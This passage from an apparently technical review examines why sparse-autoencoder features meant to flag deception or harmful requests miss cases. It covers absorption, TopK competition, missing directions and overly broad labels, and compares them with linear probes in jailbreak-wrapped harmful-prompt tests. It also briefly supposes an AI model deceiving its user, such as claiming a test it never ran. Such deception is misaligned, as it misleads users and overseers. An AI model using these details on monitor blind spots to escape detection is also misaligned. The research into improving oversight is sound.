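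Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one direction (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. The same happened in an SAE that had no explicit sparsity penalty but kept a fixed average number of features active, because absorption makes room for another feature to be active.

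A deception feature could miss cases through absorption by narrower features. Every phishing email is deceptive, so a dictionary with a phishing feature can lower its loss by leaving the deception feature inactive on those emails. The deception feature's top examples would then contain no phishing, and a reader who sees twenty real examples of deception is unlikely to notice that one kind is missing. Nobody in these experiments measured absorption for deception. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because the right answer is known for every word.

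In the spelling experiment, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ended with a word and a request for its first letter. They trained linear probes for the 26 letters on the model's raw activity at the word, then found the SAE features that best matched each probe. No SAE did as well as the probes. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for their first letter. The model might not use the first letter of some of these words, so the researchers also estimated how much its preference for the right letter would fall if they set each active feature to zero. They counted a case as absorption only if one feature had a much larger effect than any other and its direction partly matched the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

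For the word "short", setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the answer. When the team first removed the part of that feature that pointed along the "starts with S" probe, the effect disappeared. So the model used the fact that the word starts with S, and the dictionary stored that fact in a feature whose top examples are variants of "short". The "short" feature matched the probe only about a fifth as strongly as the main feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference.

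Absorption occurred in every SAE that the team tested, and its rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues later reported a rate of 0.49 for a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 65,536 features, of which an average of 40 were active per token. So in roughly half of the cases where the letter was readable from the model's activity, another feature fired instead of the letter's main feature. The figure may be too low for other purposes, since the original measure excludes cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature fires weakly.

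When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent direction vary in their artificial data, the parent feature often still fired alongside the child, at about 0.2 instead of 1. An operator could catch these weak cases with a low threshold. Under full absorption, the parent's score on "short" is exactly zero even before the ReLU, the same as on text unrelated to the letter S, so no threshold can distinguish the two.

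A group of features that includes the child can recover absorbed cases, since the child fires on all of them. But one parent may have hundreds of children, and someone has to know to include a feature labelled "short" in a detector for the letter S. Chanin and colleagues found their child features with a probe, which already requires labelled examples. If the child feature for phishing also fires on advice about how to avoid phishing, including it in the group also adds false alarms.

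### Matryoshka dictionaries

A change in training can prevent much of the absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train what they call a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested Russian dolls. They arrange the features in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to reconstruct the model's activity without help from the rest. The first 6,144 must do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five copies:

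$$\sum_{m}\left\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\right\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the copy built from the first $m$ features. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. If the parent feature is inactive on "short", the small dictionaries cannot represent the first letter at all, because the child that would supply it is not available to them. Their error goes up, and absorption no longer comes free.

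At 40 active features per token, switching from an ordinary dictionary to a Matryoshka dictionary cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the average number of features needed for a first letter from three to one. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features had a feature for female words that no longer fired on "Lily", while a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a broad feature for female words and a separate one for "Lily".

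This has held up reasonably well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that absorption generally gets worse with size in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but that Matryoshka SAEs are the exception. A newer design in *Tree SAE* (2026) performs about as well on absorption and splitting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, the public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, as trained with an added Matryoshka loss. An auditor using those dictionaries should expect less absorption than the 2024 experiments found.

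*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges that Matryoshka training helps but says it does not fully resolve the problems of SAEs. *HiPACE* (2026) also finds a gap in the theory. In a simplified case where the smallest dictionary holds a single feature, the argument that this feature will learn the parent needs a further assumption, for instance about symmetry in the data.

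A more practical worry for safety features is that the nesting protects a parent only when it sits in an earlier group than its children. The first 2,048 places go to the features that most reduce the error across ordinary text. The first letter of a word is relevant to nearly every token, but deception isn't, so a deception feature might well end up in the last group with its children, where training could absorb it as before. The first-letter results don't settle whether this happens.

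### Competition for a fixed number of places

Many SAEs control the number of active features directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ highest on each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore become inactive because other features scored higher, even if its own score has hardly changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how often this happens when somebody rewords a text. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages and measured the share of paraphrases on which a feature that was active on the original remained active. They call this sensitivity. The top-k margin is the gap at the cutoff,

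$$m=a_{(k)}-a_{(k+1)}$$

where $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. When the margin is tiny, a small change in wording can swap the last feature in for the first one out. Each active feature also has its own margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff.

Larger dictionaries usually come with a larger $k$, so the team separated the two. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$ in all nine combinations, three times each. Sensitivity for rare features, averaged over the other factor, came out as follows:

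| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ of 32, 64 and 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, while raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the result by nearly 15 percentage points. Over the same range, the share of texts with a margin below 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. Reconstruction improved, with the error in the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would therefore have meant choosing the one with the least stable rare features.

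The margins of individual features fit this account. The researchers sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by their distance from the cutoff. In the closest group, 94.1% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. The 94.1% figure probably overstates the loss of real activations. The groups total almost exactly 128 features for each of the 295 pairs of texts, which suggests that they include features that made the top 128 with negative scores. The ReLU step would have set those features to zero anyway.

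This kind of sensitivity is measured starting from texts on which the feature fired, so the fall from 0.645 to 0.497 does not show that recall fell. A larger $k$ lets in weaker activations, which are the most likely to vanish on a paraphrase, so sensitivity can fall even if each feature fires on more texts than before. Recall showed the opposite tendency in Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment, where first-letter features had high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many. Both results can hold because allowing more active features reduces absorption but also brings in more weak, unstable activations.

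Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a term to the loss. When a feature is active on a text, the term penalizes the SAE if, on a paraphrase of that text, the feature does not score clearly above the features just below the cutoff. On texts not used to choose the method, sensitivity for rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with reconstruction almost unchanged. Rare features still failed to activate on about 44% of paraphrases. A cruder approach, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all texts, quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced sensitivity.

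Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the same repair gained 1.7 points from a much higher starting level of 0.929, and on Gemma-2-9B it lost 0.8 points. The team averaged the model's activity over each passage before applying the SAE, whereas a monitor would normally read it token by token. None of the passages concerned safety. Some rare features may also correctly track a wording that the paraphrase removed. The study defines "rare" as active on 0.5% to 5% of samples. Its averages leave out features rarer than that, which by the team's counts make up nearly three quarters of those that ever fired in the main dictionary and would most likely include a feature for deception.

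A lower threshold is more likely to work against competition than against the other causes. A feature that ranks 155th on a paraphrase may still have a clearly positive score, and an engineer can read that score before the selection step and compare it with a fixed number. How many false alarms this would add is unknown. Monitoring a group of features is less promising, because the features selected instead may be unrelated to the concept. Changing the dictionary can also help, since some designs give each feature its own learned threshold. Other features then cannot displace it, although its score can still fall below that threshold.

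### Directions that the dictionary lacks

Information can also be missing from both the dictionary and its scores. In the 2024 notes from Anthropic, Chris Olah, a member of the interpretability team, points out that a dictionary of 13 million features included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model must represent at least a hundred times as many things as the dictionary did, most of them very rare. Olah compares them to dark matter and suspects that researchers may never be able to extract features rarer than some level unless training becomes much more efficient.

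This is an informal, rough estimate rather than a measurement, and it assumes that a model stores a coffee shop much as it stores a neighbourhood. But the training loss supports the same conclusion. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the average error, however badly the dictionary represents it, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to learn a feature for it. If the concept never occurs in the SAE's training data, there is no such pressure, which is a risk for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries because they lacked chat data.

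A missing direction is easy to overlook because the dictionary may still contain a feature labelled "deception", learned from novels and news reports, with convincing top examples. But when an assistant claims to have run a test that it never ran, the model may represent this along a direction that no feature covers, and that part of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

If a direction is missing from the dictionary, no threshold can recover it, and a group of features will catch such cases only by luck. A larger dictionary can recover it, as can one whose training data contain the behaviour, which is why dictionaries are retrained on chat data. Size alone has diminishing returns. When Huang and colleagues quadrupled their dictionary for Gemma-2-9B from 16,384 features to 65,536, the number of features that ever fired grew only by a factor of about 2.7, and nearly half of the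 larger dictionary was never active, though they trained on just 10 million tokens, which is very little. A linear probe on the model's raw activity avoids the problem because it doesn't use the dictionary.

### Concepts without a single direction

All of the above assumes that the model has a single direction for the concept, which a good enough dictionary would find, but it may not. Olah's notes discuss features with several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which a model could arrange in a loop. Suppose that the variants of a concept lie on a circle around the origin, and that a feature's weights point at one of them. The feature's score is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between that variant and the one in the text, so it is positive for only half of the circle. An operator cannot cover the other half by lowering the threshold below zero, because texts without the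 concept score zero and would all raise the alarm.

People use the word "deception" for flattery, bluffing at poker, forged invoices and false claims to have finished a task, but predicting text may not require a model to represent what these have in common. If so, the dictionary's separate features for them are accurate, and the mistake is labeling one of them "deception". This looks the same as feature splitting, but the remedy differs. With splitting, a smaller or nested dictionary can recover the broad feature. If the model never had a common direction, no dictionary will find one, and the only option is a separate detector for each kind of deception.

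The Anthropic team could not account for all clear instances of its test concepts with any combination of interpretable features. The notes leave open whether the dictionaries were too small or something more basic was wrong.

### Several causes at once

Rare safety concepts tend to have every property that makes a feature miss cases. Deception is rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary may lack the relevant directions, and any feature it does learn may fire weakly, close to the cutoff. Deception is also a broad concept with many specific forms, which makes splitting and absorption more likely. The forms that matter most, in which an AI system deceives its own user, are probably the rarest in the training data. The Golden Gate Bridge has these problems to a much smaller degree, if at all, so success with features like that is weak evidence about how well deception features work.

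Moderate losses at each stage can combine to produce low recall. Suppose a model deceives its users 100 times and the dictionary has a suitable direction for 70 of them. More specific features absorb 20 of the 70, and competition removes another 20. The feature fires on the remaining 30, which gives the recall of 0.3 used earlier. Eliminating competition would raise recall to 0.5. Eliminating absorption instead would raise it to only 0.42 if competition still removed two in five of the 70 cases.

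The remedies also interfere with each other. A larger dictionary has more room for rare directions, but in ordinary designs it brings more splitting and absorption. Allowing more active features per token reduces absorption but puts more features near the cutoff. Nested training eases the first conflict, at least for first-letter features, but not the second.

An engineer with some missed cases can look for the cause, starting with a linear probe trained on the raw activity for some kinds of deception and tested on the others. If the probe fails on the missed cases, the model may have no common direction for the different kinds of deception. If it succeeds, the engineer can apply it to the dictionary's reconstruction, where a failure means the dictionary has lost the direction. If the probe still works, Chanin and colleagues suggest finding the features responsible by calculating how much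 each active feature contributes along the probe's direction. A large contribution from a feature with an unrelated label points to absorption, and contributions from different features on different kinds of deception point to splitting. In a TopK dictionary, the engineer should also check whether the original feature's score was positive but just missed the cutoff.

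## Direct measurements of how often features fire when their concept is present

For a broad topic such as neuroscience, a feature's measured recall depends heavily on how researchers choose the test texts. Features have had low recall on texts that match the name of their concept and much higher recall on texts that resemble their own examples.

### Texts that match the name of the concept

Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic ran the 2024 test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets for relevance. They tested three features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had showcased (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions) but could not measure the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

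The test was generous because it counted only snippets rated 9 or 10, which should be the clearest cases, and required a feature to fire on just one of the 128 tokens in each. The model also read each snippet inside a longer passage of 2,048 tokens, which provided context for features that needed it. Even so, all three features failed to fire on most of the snippets.

The published misses are clear examples of their concepts. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage, rated 10 by Claude, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scars in the central nervous system. The transit feature missed a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines. The tourist attractions feature missed a film transcript about flying over Angkor Wat. That transcript is as much about the king who built the temple as about tourism, but the description Claude used also covered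 monuments.

Claude's ratings could be wrong. Turner and colleagues compared ratings from several versions of the model and found that few differed by more than two points, and their own spot checks agreed with the ratings. This support is limited, because models from one family can share mistakes and the comparison between versions used only snippets on which the feature was active. But for the features to have good recall, Claude would have to be wrong about more than half of its top-rated snippets, which is hard to believe given the examples.

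The team then counted how many of the top-rated snippets activated each feature in the dictionary. The three showcased features ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10%. In a dictionary of a million features, even a feature at the 0.1% mark ranks below about a thousand others that fired on more of the snippets.

For tourist attractions, one of these other features, which responds to descriptions of the attractions' history, fired on every top-rated snippet. It missed some only when the researchers included snippets with lower ratings. So the dictionary contained a feature with excellent recall for clear cases, but it was not the one people had picked out by its top examples. This supports the team's conclusion that one feature's sensitivity does not represent the whole dictionary's.

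The other two topics had no such feature. The most responsive feature for brain sciences seems to fire on descriptions of experiments with human subjects, whether or not they concern the brain. For transit, the researchers could not tell what the most responsive feature represents. An engineer could still use an uninterpretable feature as an alarm if its false-positive rate were low, but would lose the main advantage of a feature over a linear probe, which is that people can tell what it represents.

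The perfect score for tourism also needs confirming on new snippets, because the team searched the whole dictionary for the feature that did best on one set, and a feature chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on the next set. The procedure is still a good way to build a monitor. Someone who collects labelled examples of deception and counts which features fire on them may find a much better detector than someone who searches the feature labels for the word "deception".

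### Texts that resemble the feature's own examples

Another kind of test involves finding what the texts that activate a feature have in common, then checking whether the feature also fires on other texts like them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a simple version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because they worried about overly broad explanations. In earlier work, an explanation covering every use of "stop" had scored highly for a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The scoring method mostly rewarded explanations for covering the feature's activations, and this one covered them all. An alarm for the word "stop" that relied on this feature would miss "please stop". Gao and colleagues observed that such failures get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

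To catch such cases, they needed to know how often a feature fires on text that fits its explanation. Having GPT-4 predict activations over enough text would have cost too much, so they improved an existing method, Neuron to Graph, which uses a program to write explanations as short patterns of tokens. The program takes up to 16 random activations of a feature and finds, for each, the shortest run of tokens that still makes the feature fire. It then tries replacing tokens with filler and puts a wildcard in the pattern wherever the feature still fires. It can then search other text for matches to the pattern and count how many activate the feature.

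The OpenAI team calls this share "precision" because it is testing the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also describes this usage. As with detection scoring, the explanation's precision is the feature's recall, in this case its recall for the pattern.

One of their examples is a feature that responds to pranks and puns, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. It fired on nearly every match, but the patterns covered only a little over half of its activations. Another feature, whose examples are full of dates, times and serial numbers, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. These scores are little reason to call the feature unreliable, because the patterns missed almost everything it responds to and so were a poor guide to where it should fire. Any recall figure depends on the description as well as the feature. Token patterns can describe only simple features,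 so they would capture few kinds of deception.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu tried to test features without using written descriptions of them. They ran a language model over 2 million tokens. For each feature, they collected the ten excerpts with the strongest activations and five more sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each excerpt consists of the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens, gave the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for new texts that keep what the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary. A feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it fires.

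To be included, a feature had to fire often enough in the 2 million tokens to supply 15 excerpts, and at least 90% of those excerpts had to activate it when the model read them on their own. Some features need more context than an excerpt provides, and without the second requirement they could fail on every new text simply because the texts are short.

When a feature fails to fire on a new text, the feature may be unreliable or GPT-4.1-mini may have written a bad imitation. To check, the researchers showed people 102 texts, each beside real examples of a feature. The set included 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 further real examples, and 16 texts written for some other feature. One of the researchers was among the raters, but none of the raters knew where each text came from, which should have limited any bias. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable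 from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They called only one of the 62 unrelated, and rated all 16 texts for other features as unrelated or weakly related. As far as a reader can tell, then, most of the failures are misses by the feature rather than bad imitations.

The team's main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features. Most of the features that passed the filters had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less. A high interpretability score therefore does not guarantee that a feature fires reliably. Across all the features, the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

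These counts are rough because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that actually fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 probably fire more often than their scores indicate. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23. The setup also causes some of the failures, because features fail more often when the text meant to activate them comes right at the start. Tian and colleagues say this may account for three of the eight well-labelled features that scored zero.

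They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 at about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. It still fell when the team reweighted the features so that every dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones. It also fell in Matryoshka dictionaries, even though their training reduces absorption. At a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features in TopK dictionaries.

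### Why the results look so different

The showcased features in Claude 3 Sonnet failed to fire on most of the texts about their topic, while a typical feature in Gemma fired on more than 85% of the texts written to resemble its examples. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models and dictionaries. But the two tests also measure different quantities, so a feature can do well on one and badly on the other.

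Write $A$ for an active feature, $L$ for a text that matches the label and $E$ for a text that resembles the feature's own examples. The feature's recall for its label is

$$P(A\mid L)=P(A\mid L,E)\,P(E\mid L)+P(A\mid L,\text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E\mid L)$$

Suppose a feature labeled "neuroscience" has top examples that all come from popular articles about the brain. It fires on 90% of such articles and on 2% of other neuroscience texts, and the articles make up 20% of all neuroscience texts. Its recall for neuroscience is then $0.9\times0.2+0.02\times0.8$, or about 0.2. Tian and colleagues would report a sensitivity of about 0.9 for this feature and Turner and colleagues would report about 0.2, and both would be right. If a better training method raised the 0.9 to 1, the recall for neuroscience would rise only to about 0.22, because the feature would still miss 98% of the other neuroscience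 texts.

A feature labelled "deception" that is used as an alarm should catch deception, so the relevant measure is recall for the label. Sensitivity to the feature's own pattern is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the feature represents one definite thing. Measuring that sensitivity can also be a quick first check on a monitor. If a feature misses texts that closely resemble its top examples, we have little reason to expect it to do better on less familiar forms of the concept. A feature that passes this check still needs to be tested against the label.

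The gap is large when labels are broader than the features they describe, which seems to be common. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatic description of the feature, and the new texts activated the feature less often. After reading some of these texts, the team attributed the drop to descriptions that were too general and imprecise.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of inaccurate feature labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, described one feature as web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate the feature at all, but texts that mentioned particular parts of the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were chosen to show the benefits of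 a new labelling method, so they don't indicate how often labels are this far off.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how a label can be too broad and still get a perfect score. For example, a feature might fire on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably be just "Tom", and no text in the same data can reveal the mistake. To see how common the problem is, they asked language models to turn the labels of some features into regular expressions, search patterns that a program can match exactly. For roughly half of these features, the matches and the activations agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.995. The other half had labels that were too broad to varying degrees, so the features missed some of the text that their labels described.

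Dugan and colleagues call this an informal check and do not report how much each feature missed. They were building a detector of AI-written text from features of Gemma-2-2B. These features were also an easy case, because many of the most useful ones respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which a regular expression captures well. Labels for abstract behaviour are unlikely to be more exact than labels for such simple features.

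The same paper seems to contain an extreme case of low recall, although Dugan and colleagues do not discuss it as one. In a version of Gemma trained to tell human peer reviews from AI-written ones, a feature labeled "academic review feedback or peer review decisions" has a validation score of 0.87 out of 1. It fired on 96,612 reviews by GPT-4o but only 229 by people. The human texts are all peer reviews too, and there are at least 78,205 of them, because another feature fired on that many. Assuming both counts use the same set of human reviews, the feature's recall for its label is below 0.3% on reviews by people. The feature probably responds to something characteristic of GPT-4o's reviews, while the label describes only their subject. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI reviews, its overall recall could be up to about 50%, which would hide that it misses nearly every review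 written by a person.

The filters in Tian and colleagues' study widen the gap further. In the dictionaries of about a million features, the rule about excerpts removed 79% of the features to which the team applied it, compared with 51% at 65,000, so the comparison between sizes uses a smaller and more select share of features as dictionaries grow. Across 112 smaller dictionaries from SAEBench, the same filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The lower average includes features that failed only because the texts were too short for them, while the higher one excludes features that depend on longer context. A feature for deception may well be among those excluded, since a single sentence rarely shows whether a statement is deceptive.

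A separate rule removed features that fired on fewer than about one token in 133,000, because they could not supply 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens. Suppose a deception feature fires on ten tokens in one conversation out of 10,000, and each conversation is 1,000 tokens long. That is one token in a million, far too rare to be included. The published averages therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, so 0.85 is not a reliable estimate for a safety feature.

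### What researchers measured in 2026

Researchers can avoid the question of what a label means by using artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated simulated model activity from 16,384 known concepts, many arranged in families where a child concept occurs only with its parent. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on this activity, paired each feature with the concept whose direction it matched best, and counted how often the feature fired when that concept was present and when it was absent.

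None of the dictionary designs was perfect. Precision and recall traded off as the number of active features changed, as they do in real language models. Matryoshka dictionaries had the best F1, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Every concept in this data has a single direction, so the errors cannot come from concepts that the model represents with several directions. But the dictionary is too small to give at least three quarters of the concepts their own feature. The average recall counts only concepts that were the best match for some feature, so it overstates how well the dictionary would detect a particular concept that someone needs to monitor.

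Photographs that people have annotated also provide an independent record of where a concept is present. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used annotated bird photographs to test dictionaries for image models. For all four dictionary designs tested, groups of features matched the annotated attributes better than any single feature did. When the method retrieved four images for purple underparts, none showed the attribute. The paper attributes this to the attribute's rarity, which left the dictionary too few examples to learn a feature for it. Although image models differ from language models, these results agree with what Turner and colleagues found for brain sciences, and purple underparts are a fair analogy for rare safety concepts.

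No 2026 study seems to have measured how often a single feature labelled with a safety concept, such as "deception" or "harmful request", fires when that concept is present. The closest work tests classifiers trained on many features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, compares deception probes that use SAE features with probes that use the model's raw activations. A classifier can combine features that each cover a different part of the concept, so its recall can be high even if every feature misses most cases.

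Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a further reason to be careful with any reported recall figure. They took 1,000 prompts and changed either the surroundings, by adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, or small details such as punctuation. They measured features at the same part of the request each time, in 27 dictionaries for eight language models. In every dictionary, changes to the surroundings shifted feature activity more strongly and consistently than small edits did. So a safety feature's recall on bare requests may not hold for the same requests inside a long document or a system's template, which is how a monitor in use would often receive them, though Mei and Ma did not measure recall for a labelled feature.

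## Experiments on detecting harmful requests

Researchers have published large collections of harmful requests, each labeled independently of whether any feature fired on it. Experimenters can therefore directly count the harmful requests that a feature misses, which is much harder for most other safety concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the central experiment. The team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that people outside interpretability already cared about.

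### A linear probe against one feature and twenty

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described experiments on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if the model complied.

The team chose this task because they thought SAEs might do better on it than linear probes. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few features would have to rely on the concepts that matter, and so should handle unfamiliar prompts better. To test this, they needed "out-of-distribution" prompts, which differ systematically from those used in training.

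The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The team also wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply. Most of these jailbreaks set up a role-play. The team used four in training and held back two others for the out-of-distribution test. They made difficult harmless cases by pairing alarming text with an innocuous task, such as counting its words. The final dataset had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

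A linear probe on the model's activity at layer 20 reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. The test was generous to the feature, because the team picked it for its performance on labelled examples, which someone searching the feature labels for "harmful request" could not have done.

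Groups of features did better, but not in the way the team had predicted. With about 20 features, a classifier could fit the training prompts and did almost perfectly on validation prompts of the same kind. It did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution prompts, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped.

The original dictionaries had not been trained on real conversations with the model, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single feature then came close to the probe out of distribution. Training new dictionaries on chat data from the start worked about as well. The missing chat data therefore explains only part of the gap. It may also have handicapped the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

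To measure how much the dictionary loses as a whole, they also trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the model's activity. On prompts like those in training, this probe's AUROC was within 0.003 of the ordinary probe's. Out of distribution, it was lower by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. Given pairs of one harmless and one harmful out-of-distribution prompt, the ordinary probe scored the harmless prompt higher in at most about 1 pair in 1,000, while the probe on the original dictionary's reconstruction did so in about 1 in 20. Choosing better features would not remove this loss, because the probe already had the output of all of them.

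### Why the features fell short

Smith and colleagues give several explanations and guess that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, so even a perfect dictionary would fail the test. It may also be a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the data, though that would make it surprising that linear probes generalise so well. Or the model may contain the basic concepts, but the dictionary represents them badly or lacks some of their directions. Finally, a dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the training data as cleanly as the real ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features need not make it favour the real ones.

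The gap on the reconstruction is good evidence that the dictionary loses relevant information. The evidence is weaker for the simplest explanation of that loss, that the dictionary had seen too few harmful requests. The team added the prompts from their probing experiment to the dictionary's training data and found no significant difference, though they say their setup may be too noisy to show one.

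Some evidence also suggests that models may represent harmful intent in more than one way. Llorente-Saguer fitted two harm directions in each of four small instruction-tuned models, one from each neuron's highest value over the whole prompt and one from the last token only. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, which is close to perpendicular, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Removing the last-token direction from the model's activations barely changed detection by the other method. He leaves open whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or two separate ones. If they are separate, a dictionary could represent one perfectly and still capture only part of what the model encodes about harm.

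Accidental patterns in the data were a problem. In an early version of the DeepMind data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Similarly, in Llorente-Saguer's data, a rule based only on the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. An SAE user who picked the best feature on such data would get a punctuation detector, whose recall would drop from excellent in the test to very low in use.

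The DeepMind team found the problem by looking at the features, then cleaned the data for every method. They point out that the cleaning slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, since the linear probe would otherwise probably have learned the same patterns and generalised worse.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* lists "poor feature sensitivity" among the wider problems that made the team pessimistic about SAEs, but gives no figures for it. One reader wrote more bluntly in notes on the post, "Seemingly interpretable latents have many false negatives." The experiment measures how well the best features rank prompts, so it doesn't directly test how often a feature with a convincing label fails to activate on a harmful prompt.

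After this and several other negative results, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Where features have matched or beaten probes

Five months earlier, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, had reported better results for features. The team trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using either a dictionary's features or the model's raw activity. In their hardest test, they translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The classifier built on features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one built on raw activity.

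The experiments were presented as preliminary, like results at a lab meeting. The features' advantage over raw activations appeared mainly on synthetic prompts. On a dataset labeled "human", raw activations did slightly better than features from Claude 3 Sonnet. If people wrote those prompts, as the label suggests, that dataset is probably the closest to what a monitor would receive.

Part of the difference from DeepMind's result comes from how the classifiers combine tokens. A prompt has many tokens, and each feature has an activation on every one of them. The Anthropic team kept the highest value of each feature, a step called max-pooling, and gave the results to a linear classifier:

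$$z_i=\max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t),\qquad \text{score}=b+\sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens, and training sets the weights $\beta_i$ and the constant $b$. With max-pooling, a feature that fires on one word in the middle of a long prompt still counts in full, whereas a classifier that reads only the last token depends on the model having carried the information forward. According to the Anthropic team, max-pooling allowed features to beat raw activity on every synthetic dataset. Features suit max-pooling better than neurons do, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings may reach its maximum on a word that has nothing to do with the concept.

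Max-pooling also makes false positives more likely. If a feature fires by mistake on each token independently with probability $q$, it fires somewhere in a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is almost 10%. The Anthropic team noted that max-pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They suspected that this let it overfit the synthetic data, which could explain why reading only the last token worked better on the "human" dataset.

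In DeepMind's experiments, max-pooling was only slightly better than reading the token that closes the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because the model had already gathered most of the information about harm at that token.

The dictionaries also differed. The Anthropic team added extra biology text to its dictionary's training data, which improved results on every dataset except "human". Biology made up 90% of the mix for the test with translated prompts. Adding text on the monitored topic is a plausible remedy for missing directions, but it requires knowing in advance what to monitor for.

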